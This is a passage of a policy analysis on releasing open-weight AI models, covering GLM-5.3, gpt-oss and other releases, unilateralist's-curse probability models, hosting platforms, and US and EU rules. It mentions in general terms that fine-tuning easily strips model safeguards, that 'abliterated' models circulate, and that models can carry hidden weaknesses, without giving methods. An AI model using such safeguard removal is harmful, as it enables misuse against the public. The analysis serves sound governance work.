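The red lines come from a separate framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If a developer discovers only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, hosting platforms, companies and governments have to limit the damage.

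The yellow zone is the difficult one for open weights, because developers can no longer restrict access once the weights are public. A model should therefore reach the green zone before its developer publishes the weights without restrictions. The framework does not state this explicitly. It lists "staged or gradual release" as a treatment for yellow models but does not specify what must be true before the last stage.

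On 14 August, GLM-5.3 fitted the yellow zone well because Z.ai had recognised a serious risk, given partners early access and kept the weights private. Two weeks later, Z.ai published the weights for everyone, which is the treatment for green models. Either the risk had fallen enough for the model to count as green, or Z.ai published the weights of a model that was still yellow.

There is a reasonable case for green. GLM-5.3 was still well behind the closed frontier at building attacks, and few people have the hardware to run it. Cornelißen notes that even the most heavily compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, and that anyone who can afford a machine to run it could already pay for access to a commercial model. Defenders also gained a strong tool that no provider can take away. But an attacker who runs a private copy, unlike one who pays for access, has no provider that can block them.

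The case against classifying GLM-5.3 as green seems stronger. The green zone requires the risk to be acceptable even after someone deliberately removes the model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing, like OpenAI's of gpt-oss, a necessary step before release, and Z.ai's model card reports none. GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to bypass, and it was considerably better at building attacks than earlier open models. On the public evidence, it was still yellow when Z.ai published it, unless Z.ai has reassuring unpublished results.

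It is harder to say whether the model was red. Its success in some of Irregular's simulated attacks is worrying but doesn't show how it would perform against a well-defended company, and the framework leaves what counts as red to an overall judgement.

The framework reserves outside audits and its strictest testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier, so the choice of benchmark also affects how a model is tested. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of that frontier on CyberGym and far behind it on ExploitBench. A company with such results could advertise its CyberGym score while using its ExploitBench score to justify less testing. ExploitBench is more relevant to a decision about cyberattacks because it measures progress towards an attack, but a cautious developer would follow whichever result requires stricter testing.

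### Who wrote the scheme

The framework presents Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of structured release, and three of the framework's eight named contributors work at Z.ai. It reports that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing the safety evaluations, but the source it cites is Z.ai's own statement of 14 August, two weeks before the weights came out. That statement can show what Z.ai planned, but it can't confirm that the company finished the evaluations first.

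The framework also cites a document from mid-September, so the framework came out after the release. Z.ai may have been using a draft in August, but outsiders had no published version to hold it to. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters in August that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. He may well be right, and such a delay is a real change in a field where developers compete on speed. But Wagner's employer co-wrote the framework and he gave feedback on the text, so his praise is not independent.

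Still, the document contains an admission unfavorable to Z.ai, that safety training is the only protection that continues to apply after publication. It also acknowledges that further training can easily undo this protection. Together, these points are a strong argument against relying on two weeks of hardening.

### OpenAI and gpt-oss

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice in 2025. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the release to later in the summer because the research team had done something unexpected that he thought was worth waiting for. On 11 July, days before the planned release, he postponed it again without setting a new date. He said OpenAI wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas again, and pointed out that nobody can take weights back once they are released. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

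OpenAI made its release decision alone, based on the worst-case test described earlier. It was much more open about its evidence than Z.ai, publishing its method, the scores and the threshold that would have counted as "High". Three outside groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of the changes they suggested. Other researchers could not test the versions that OpenAI had made dangerous, but they could run their own attacks on the published weights.

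OpenAI has not disclosed how much of this testing took place during the 25 days, or what it would have done if the model had reached High. But naming a threshold before release makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. Outsiders can check OpenAI's release decision against that threshold, whereas Z.ai gave them a date to check.

OpenAI could also publish this model without giving away its main product. The model was weaker overall than the company's best closed models, and two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a closed model that was stronger still. Publishing the open model could also win back developers who had moved to DeepSeek and Qwen. These circumstances made the decision easier but not worse, and they mean the gpt-oss case doesn't show whether OpenAI would release the weights of a model that competed with its flagship.

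### Meta, Mistral and Moonshot

Meta's decisions have changed along with its business. In July 2024, when it published Llama 3.1 405B, Mark Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that Meta could give its models away because selling access to them wasn't its business model. Meta had tested whether the model helped volunteers plan biological and chemical attacks or carry out cyberattacks, and reported no significant improvement over what they could do without it. Meta published a summary of these studies but not the full data.

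A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about which models it opened, because more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns. In April 2026, Meta offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Both safety and competition may have contributed to this decision. Chinese developers had built on Llama's published methods, and a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on AI has more reason to keep the result to itself. Both reasons favoured a closed model, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more.

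Meta returned to open weights later in 2026 with Muse Glimmer. It now evidently decides model by model, which fits both a careful safety policy and a plan to give away some models to attract customers for others. The clearest way to tell which would be to compare the test results for an open model with those for a closed one. Safety would be a good explanation if only the closed model crossed a published risk threshold, but commerce would be a better one if neither came close.

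Mistral has usually moved between open and closed releases for commercial reasons. It published its first model in September 2023 as a bare download link, and warned users that the version trained to follow instructions had no moderation mechanisms. Later it kept some of its larger models closed, published others for research while selling commercial licences, and released Mistral Large 3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in December 2025. It offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 before the weights. A preview lets a company earn money and collect complaints before it gives up control of the model. It is a safety measure only if the company also looks for dangerous abilities during the preview and would withhold the weights if it found them.

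Moonshot also offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service before releasing the weights, apparently without presenting this as a safety measure. The service opened on 16 July, and Moonshot promised the weights by 27 July. Those eleven days gave two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, enough time for preliminary tests of the hosted model's hacking ability, but Moonshot had not committed to wait for their results. Z.ai's delay was longer, had a safety purpose and involved vetted partners, yet for Kimi K3 the public could read a government assessment within weeks of launch. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights came out. Waiting for it would have extended Z.ai's delay from two weeks to about five.

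### Policies that could block a release

Some developers have written safety policies that set conditions in advance for developing or releasing a model. Zhang describes these policies as if-then commitments: if a model crosses a certain capability threshold, the company must apply certain safeguards before going further. Such policies became common after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

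Meta's first policy, the *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, applied this most directly to open weights. Meta would not release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and would stop developing one that would uniquely enable such an attack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases a model rated High in capability. For open weights that comes close to a ban, since the safeguards would have to keep working even when people try to remove them. Amazon, which published Ergo in December, has promised not to deploy a model above its critical thresholds without adequate safeguards.

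In December 2025, METR, which tracks such policies, counted twelve companies that had published one. They included OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, all of which have released the weights of some models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Xiaomi, Mistral and Z.ai were not on the list. The companies without a published policy were mostly those that now have the strongest open models. A company may have unpublished internal rules, but outsiders can't check whether it follows them.

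Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul promises, which set a deadline of February 2025. Z.ai has since partly kept them, because the framework it wrote with Concordia AI recommends suspending the release of a red-zone model. But the framework addresses developers in general and doesn't commit Z.ai to test its next model in a particular way, publish the zone it assigns, or let anyone else check the result.

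A published policy is only a promise. The company that wants to release the model usually runs the tests and decides whether a threshold has been crossed, and it can rewrite the policy. Zhang notes that the real-world effect of these policies is largely untested and that nobody knows whether companies would follow them under pressure. His example of a company keeping a model from the public because of a high threshold is Anthropic's Mythos, but Anthropic does not publish its models' weights anyway. An open-weight developer would face an equally strong test if its own policy required it to withhold a finished model that its customers were waiting for and its competitors were about to match.

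## What follows when any one developer can release?

If a developer withholds a finished model because its own policy requires it, that protects the public only as long as every other developer with an equally capable model also withholds theirs.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Several parties can each take a step that affects everybody, and each judges separately whether the step would do good. Since only one party needs to act, the outcome depends on whoever has the most favourable opinion of the step. If the step is harmful, that is whoever most underestimates the harm.

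Suppose ten developers each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and each wants to publish only if its model is safe. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

In the paper's model, a step has a true value V, and each of N parties sees V plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, a party mistakes a harmful step for a good one with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and the step goes ahead with probability

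P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, the probability P that at least one party releases is about 50% for four parties and 82% for ten. Nobody in this model is selfish or biased towards optimism. The average of the ten estimates is probably close to the true value, but the highest is probably too high, and its error tends to grow with the number of parties. Auctions have the same problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

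The model leaves out the profit developers make from publishing. If the expected profit adds half a unit to each developer's estimate, the chance that at least one of the ten publishes rises from 82% to over 97%.

One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

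Ten developers is probably too many to assume for a new frontier model, because at first its developer may be the only one able to release anything like it. The risk of a mistaken release grows as others catch up, even if nobody's judgement gets worse. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with two developers and 41% with five.

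### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

Developers can reduce the danger by sharing what their tests find. If a joint worst-case test cut each developer's error rate from 10% to 2%, the chance that at least one of ten published would fall from 65% to 18%. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that people often still disagree after sharing all they know, and that the information may be dangerous to spread. One example is a detailed account of how a model builds an attack.

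The 65% figure also assumes that developers make mistakes independently. They probably don't, because they use many of the same benchmarks and methods. If all ten relied on a single test that missed the danger 10% of the time, they would all miss it together, and the chance of a release would be 10%. If they relied on that test in half of cases and on independent judgements in the rest, the chance would be about 38%.

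Correlated errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make voting, one of its best remedies, less effective. If ten independent developers vote and release needs six votes, they approve about one in 7,000 dangerous models. If they rely on the shared test half the time, they approve about one in 20, because all ten vote for release whenever they rely on the test and it fails.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the curse depends on developers taking their own evidence at face value. A developer's choice matters only if nobody else releases the model. In that case, the others have presumably seen signs of danger, and a sensible developer should give their evidence some weight. But if all developers reason this way and hold back regardless of their own tests, they can no longer learn anything from each other's restraint.

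The post describes a stable compromise in which a party with favourable evidence acts only some of the time. With fifteen parties whose evidence is right 75% of the time, each should act on favourable evidence in about 15% of cases. By the same formula, a harmful step then goes ahead 43% of the time, compared with 99% if every party always acts on favourable evidence. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

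Companies won't release models by lottery, but a developer can still ask why capable rivals have held back, though for open weights it will often learn little from the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have commercial reasons to keep even a harmless flagship model private, so their decision not to publish weights is only weak evidence that a similar model is dangerous.

### A veto for everyone

Giving every developer a veto would stop most mistaken releases, but a good model would then stay private if any one developer overestimated its danger. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution that the rest support.

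The table compares several rules for ten developers, assuming that each independently misjudges any model, dangerous or good, 10% of the time.

| Rule | Dangerous model published | Good model withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can publish | 65% | Almost never |
| Any one can block | Almost never | 65% |
| One chosen developer decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| Six of ten must agree | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Eight of ten must agree | Almost never | 7% |

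Bostrom and colleagues point out that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the group's bias without requiring anyone to communicate. They don't recommend this rule, since the tallest person may have poor judgement and few people would accept it. A vote works much better if people's errors are independent. A developer can still publish a model it once withheld, but nobody can undo a publication, so it may be reasonable to require more than a simple majority to approve a release.

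Deciding who should vote is harder. A vote limited to developers with an equally capable model excludes companies that chose not to build one because they thought it too dangerous, as well as millions of people whom the release would affect. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems without settling them. They also suggest that someone who can't organise a vote should imagine one and act only if most of the others would approve. Today's open-weight developers would usually favour publication in such a vote, because they already publish their own models. Including closed developers or the public could change the result.

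People who favour openness can also object that progress often depends on someone who defies the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises this objection and notes that the original paper concedes much of it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that independent action may have done more good than harm overall, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access presumably opposed it. They reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that earlier societies may have been too obedient, so that some rashness helped. Neither side has counted how often independent action helped or did harm. The objection is weaker for dangerous weights than for most new ideas, because people can usually abandon an idea that turns out badly.

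### What a delay buys

A developer that withholds a model usually only postpones public access to its abilities until a rival publishes an equivalent, perhaps four months later.

Holding back a release achieves more if the developers before you also held back. Suppose three developers reach the same level in January, May and September. If the first holds back, it delays access until May, and if the second also holds back, the delay lasts until September. But if the first publishes in January, the second can no longer delay access by holding back in May. The delay is also shorter when there are more rivals. If each rival needs a year on average and is equally likely to finish in any month, a developer that holds back can expect to delay access by 12 months with one rival, but by only four months with three.

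A delay of t months is worth roughly

t(h − b) + G

where h is the expected harm from the weights in each month they are public, b is the benefit they bring in each month, and G is the later harm that people prevent by preparing during the delay. If h is greater than b, even a delay that nobody uses is worth having. If b is greater, as supporters of most releases believe, the delay is worth having only if the preparations prevent more harm than the public loses by waiting.

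Computer security offers a good chance of that. Suppose defenders who know about a set of flaws repair 20% of those remaining each month. In two weeks, the time Z.ai waited before publishing GLM-5.3, they would repair about 11% of the original flaws. In four months they would repair 59%, and in the next four only another 24%. The first few months are therefore the most valuable, if defenders can find the flaws. They are more likely to find them with early access to the model, which Anthropic gave vetted organisations for Mythos Preview.

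Four months is too short to develop and distribute most defences against a new biological weapon. It might be long enough for companies that sell synthetic DNA to start checking orders, if they had already prepared to do so. Delaying a release could still prevent a lot of expected damage if the threat is very severe. If a release adds a 1% yearly chance of an attack that would do $300 billion in damage, delaying it by four months avoids an expected $1 billion in damage.

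Closed developers already create this kind of delay by keeping their weights private. The *Singapore Consensus* on research priorities for AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Defenders can use that time only if they have access to the closed models.

### Who can influence a release?

Companies that rent out processors have the most influence before training ends. They can refuse to supply a developer or insist on safety tests first. After training, the developer can take the weights elsewhere, because even GLM-5.3's 744 billion weights, at one byte each, fit on an ordinary one-terabyte disk. Owners of computers have also helped bring about open releases. For example, French state bodies granted computing time for BLOOM, which its developers planned from the start to publish.

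A coalition's sponsor has more control if it also trains the model. Nvidia does both in the Nemotron Coalition and has chosen to make the base model open, according to Nvidia's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*. The other members can threaten to withhold data and tests from the next model, but if a finished model looks dangerous, Nvidia already has their contributions to it.

Large customers can reward publication, as some did when they offered Moonshot commitments after it released Kimi K2.5. Airbnb's insistence on American hosting providers doesn't affect what Alibaba publishes. Customers could refuse to pay for hosted access to a model until an independent body had tested it. That would pressure developers that depend on hosting income, but much less so a company such as Nvidia, which earns its money from processors.

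Cloud hosts make a release more useful to companies that don't want to run large models themselves, as Fireworks did for Cursor. If Fireworks declined to host a dangerous model, many of these companies would find it harder to access, but a competitor could still offer it.

Outside evaluators helped OpenAI improve its tests of gpt-oss before release. But when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, Moonshot hadn't agreed to wait for their findings. An evaluator in that position can warn the public but can't make the developer wait.

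Hosting platforms can remove a model after its release. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported on 11 November that Hugging Face had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks. But many similar models remained. In July, the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which indicate that someone has removed their safeguards.

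The British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism later counted more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored models on Hugging Face, according to Yeni Şafak's *Most AI models fail terrorism safety tests*. The earlier count may have defined such models differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that their number quadrupled. In the non-profit's tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for safety before modification and about 3 afterwards. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the non-profit found no evidence that terrorist groups were using the models it tested.

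Hugging Face replied that it regularly moderates content that breaks its rules, but that some of the non-profit's recommendations could undermine open research. Researchers do have legitimate uses for models without refusals, but that defence is less convincing for some of the image tools on the platform. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of nine leading tools would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and that only 3% of the tools had any moderation.

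A platform can make an altered model harder to find, which probably stops some casual users. But Tse and colleagues note that the original model's use restrictions don't reliably carry over when someone uploads a derivative, so moderators may have to judge each version separately. Platforms also face the unilateralist's curse. If five platforms each independently have an 80% chance of refusing a harmful model, the chance that at least one accepts it is 67%. A developer can also release a model without a platform, as Mistral did with its first.

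### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models, according to Nvidia. The companies have agreed on the sale, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027.

Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) says that buying Hugging Face puts Nvidia at the centre of the open-source movement. Nvidia would own the main platform where people find open models, and it also trains such models and sells most of the processors that run them. Nvidia says that the platform will remain open to the whole industry and that users won't need Nvidia processors to build or deploy models through it.

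The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry concerns competition and is not evidence of wrongdoing.

The effect could be to improve or worsen safety. Nvidia sells more processors when more people run models, which gives it a reason to remove as few models as possible. But it also has far more to lose than Hugging Face did from a scandal over abusive images or cyberattacks, and far more money to spend on moderation.

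Nvidia's promise of neutrality could make safety decisions harder. If it removed a competitor's dangerous model while continuing to host its own Nemotron models, the competitor could accuse it of abusing its position. Keeping the model online to avoid that accusation would leave the public at risk. Nvidia could defend its decision more easily if it published removal rules that also covered its own models and had people outside its model business apply them.

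### Could a slowdown hold?

In 2026 the heads and employees of some leading laboratories called for slower development of frontier AI. Laboratories that keep their strongest models closed can slow their own work, but they can't stop others from training and releasing models.

Suppose closed developers are four months ahead and halve their pace, while open developers continue as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after eight months. If the closed developers stop completely, it disappears after four. After the lead disappears, the most capable models would be ones anyone could download and alter.

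This calculation assumes that the followers would keep their pace if the leaders slowed down. But if they learn a lot from the leaders' published methods or train on the answers of closed models, they would slow down too. Dario Amodei, one of the laboratory heads who called for a slower pace, thinks that Chinese developers gain a great deal from training on those answers. If he is right, the lead would last longer than the calculation suggests. But the followers also make progress of their own, and nobody has measured how much of their pace depends on others.

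In July, Amodei proposed global safety tests, limits on chip sales, and limits on copying from closed models. These proposals address part of this problem, but they may work against each other, since a government may be less willing to accept tests from a country that is restricting its access to chips. Amodei could answer that the restrictions give that government a reason to negotiate.

Scientists have paused research before. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. AI developers would find it harder to wait because they have investors and paying customers, and many compete across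 borders.

A narrower agreement might be easier to reach. Developers could continue training and selling hosted access but wait several months before publishing the weights of models above a certain level of ability. Breaches would be easy to detect because a public release is hard to hide, whereas a company could agree to slow its training and continue in secret. But a single breach would make that capability permanently available, while a company caught training in secret could still stop.

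The *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio and colleagues, offers some basis for such an agreement. It describes managing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest, and its contributors include people from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. But they agreed on research priorities, which is much easier than agreeing to hold back a product.

Developers that distrust each other could make conditional promises, each agreeing to wait only as long as certain rivals do. Some companies already have rules that let them weaken their safeguards when a competitor does, so tying one company's safety measures to another's isn't new. The first release would end the arrangement, but until then it would delay release longer than any developer could by waiting alone.

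## What do governments require of open-weight developers?

A government could replace promises between developers with a rule that binds all of them within its territory. As of early December 2026, none of the United States, the European Union and China seems to require official approval before a developer publishes a model's weights. The European Union comes closest, because it requires developers of the largest models to notify it and to test those models. The United States relies on voluntary tests and restricts its own agencies' use of Chinese AI. China's binding rules mostly cover companies that offer AI services to the public.

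### Thirty days' access for the US government

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and general release.

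An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The difference matters if the government uses the time to fix software, and the order also sets up a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute repairs. If defenders repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month, as in the earlier example, they fix 20% in 30 days and almost half in 90 (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%).

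The order does not mention open weights, so a company such as Nvidia could take part on the same terms as OpenAI. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model. An official who found during the 30 days that a model had a dangerous ability could warn the developer but could not use this order to stop the release.

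The US government has stronger powers, as it showed in June when it used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5. Similar controls could perhaps stop a developer from publishing weights, but they would do little about weights that anyone can already download. US export rules generally exclude technology that is already public.

### The August exemption

A White House official confirmed that the administration completed the voluntary framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials presented it to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so the public knows about its treatment of open models only from unnamed sources.

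Three of them told Politico that the framework does not apply to open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American reports, describes an exemption for American open models, while The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Chinese ones are exempt too. Both accounts can be right, because if the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, as Xinhua's sources say, then every open model is exempt.

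Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at a conference that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that the administration wants to support American open-source models. He also argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. The August framework is voluntary, so his argument against compulsory rules doesn't explain why open models should be left out.

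Cost and competition are a better explanation. The administration supports open models because they give start-ups a cheaper and more dependable alternative to closed developers' services, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. A White House official told Reuters on 24 November that "strong support" for them was long-standing policy. Testing would also take a larger share of a small developer's income than of OpenAI's. The US government could not easily persuade Moonshot to hand over a model before release, so a programme that included open models might delay only the American ones.

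The exemption was a setback for Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory tests for both open and closed models. Its main weakness is that the order's cyber benchmark already excludes weak models, so the exemption affects only open models strong enough to pass the benchmark. Those are the models the government would most want to examine before release.

The Straits Times reports that the administration sped up its work after Anthropic warned in April about the hacking ability of Mythos. In August, less than four weeks after the White House meeting, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which completed nearly as many attacks as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test of browser flaws. No voluntary American framework would have obliged Z.ai to wait, but the release showed that open models had reached the kind of ability that prompted the order.

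Government testers can still download an open model the day it is released, but by then they can only warn people about it. Xinhua says open models could face review later if their abilities increase sharply. That would help only if someone noticed the increase before release, when usually just the developer and its partners have the model.

Nvidia and Meta, which both publish weights, have also signed the administration's AI accord, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. On 3 December the signatories agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor for model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If Nvidia meets these deadlines, it will have an auditor before Nemotron 4 Super comes out. But the controls described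 so far are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and a company can apply them only to models it runs itself, not to copies that others have downloaded.

### Rules about Chinese models

Most other US federal measures depend on where a model comes from. They would treat open and closed Chinese models much the same, and would not apply to open American models.

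| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | Bars DeepSeek products from federal civilian systems and purchases | In force since July 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Would bar federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them | Bill, introduced on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Would bar the Defense Department from using models linked to ten Chinese companies, and their derivatives | Proposal, not law by mid-October |
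| Disclosure plan | Would make US companies state publicly that they use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
| Sanctions over distillation | Would punish Chinese developers that copied American models | Threatened in July, not imposed by November |

The DeepSeek order is the only one of these measures known to be in force. The Department of Homeland Security published a notice in the Federal Register on 20 October that excludes DeepSeek's products from purchases by civilian agencies and removes them from those agencies' systems, according to the text quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. The order is numbered 2026-01 and dated 24 July, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter to 26 June. The order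 does not cover national security systems, which fall under other authorities. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

The order also affects government contractors. Those with the relevant clause in their contracts must check whether they or their subcontractors supplied a DeepSeek product or used one in the work. They must report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days of the order, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order.

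The department's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own service and app. It objects that the company keeps data on servers in China, collects personal information and could have to hand over what federal employees type. These objections don't apply to an agency that runs downloaded weights on an American server. The department also says the models themselves "may contain malware", but the research it cites found security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. A model can have a hidden weakness in its weights, but flaws in an app are poor evidence that DeepSeek's models do.

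But the order also covers products that other companies developed "using DeepSeek implementations". Many of these probably never send data to China, so the order is too broad if the danger lies in Chinese servers. It also names no other Chinese developer, so it leaves out most Chinese weights if those are the danger. For example, Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to Hindustan Times.

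Congress may extend the restrictions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill defines derivative models to include those substantially derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. Cursor's Composer 2 would very likely count, because Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, whose developer, Moonshot, is on the list. Some American open models could be affected too. Nvidia trained its 2025 Llama-Nemotron models partly on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and the Defense Department would have to decide whether that makes them "substantially" derived.

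The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring private companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times. The aim is to discourage use of these models without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

Customers would learn little about safety from a notice naming a model's country of origin, though supporters of disclosure can point out that customers and investigators currently learn about Chinese base models by accident, as they did with Composer 2. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers with filters may be more careful than one that runs an American model without them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash told congressional investigators it treats a model's inputs,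 outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the files cryptographically. Disclosing such measures would be more useful than disclosing only the country of origin.

The investigators, from two House committees, published their report in November. They warned of growing risks from Chinese models but said ordinary security tests might not detect them. Uren finds this "a bit handwavy", because any AI system could have undetected weaknesses. He thinks the greater risk is that American developers lose to models that are good enough and far cheaper, and he supports the investigators' proposal that the government help build up American open models. Chinese models can cost as little as one-thirtieth of the American price per token. If that gap remains, a notice on a website will probably not change many companies' minds.

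The threatened sanctions concern distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese companies guilty of stealing intellectual property this way could face sanctions. ExecutiveGov reports that in September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA linked six companies to industrial-scale distillation, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. No punishment had followed by November. Zhou found in mid-October that the government had not put any of these developers on the Entity List for distillation. The list restricts American exports to the companies on it.

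Sanctions would be poorly suited to controlling published weights. They could cut a developer off from chips, banks and paying American customers, which might slow its next model. But it would lose hosting income and still have every incentive to attract users with free models. David Sacks has suggested that closed developers' technical defences could make government action less urgent. Anthropic claims its defences have reduced by 90% to 99% the reasoning text that others can extract from its models, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

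### State laws

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, while the federal government has held back, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train a model. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

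SB 53 covers open-weight models because it defines deployment to include giving others a model to use, modify or copy. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on its assessment of catastrophic risks when it deploys a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law gives no official the power to forbid a release, but a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. If Meta published a model that its framework ruled out, it could therefore be violating the law, though for a company of that size the publicity would matter more than the money.

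Parts of SB 53 take account of open release. The framework has to describe how the developer protects "unreleased" weights from theft, so a company doesn't have to protect weights it has already released. Developers must also report unauthorised modifications of the weights that lead to death or injury, but this would rarely apply to an open model because a permissive licence authorises users to modify it. The developer would still have to report a catastrophe that its model caused, if it found out.

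The threshold probably excludes most open models. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all its weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.8 × 10²⁵, less than half of California's threshold. Reflection's Beam has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion at a time, according to Zhou. It would need about 725 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶. (The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a good deal.)

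New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California's law, though developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law exempts open weights. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause could have blocked an open release, but the amendments removed it.

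The federal government may yet override state AI laws. Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would temporarily set some of them aside, and that the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

### What Europe lifts, and where the relief ends

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. These rules took effect in August 2025 and exempt open-source models from some of the duties.

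| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
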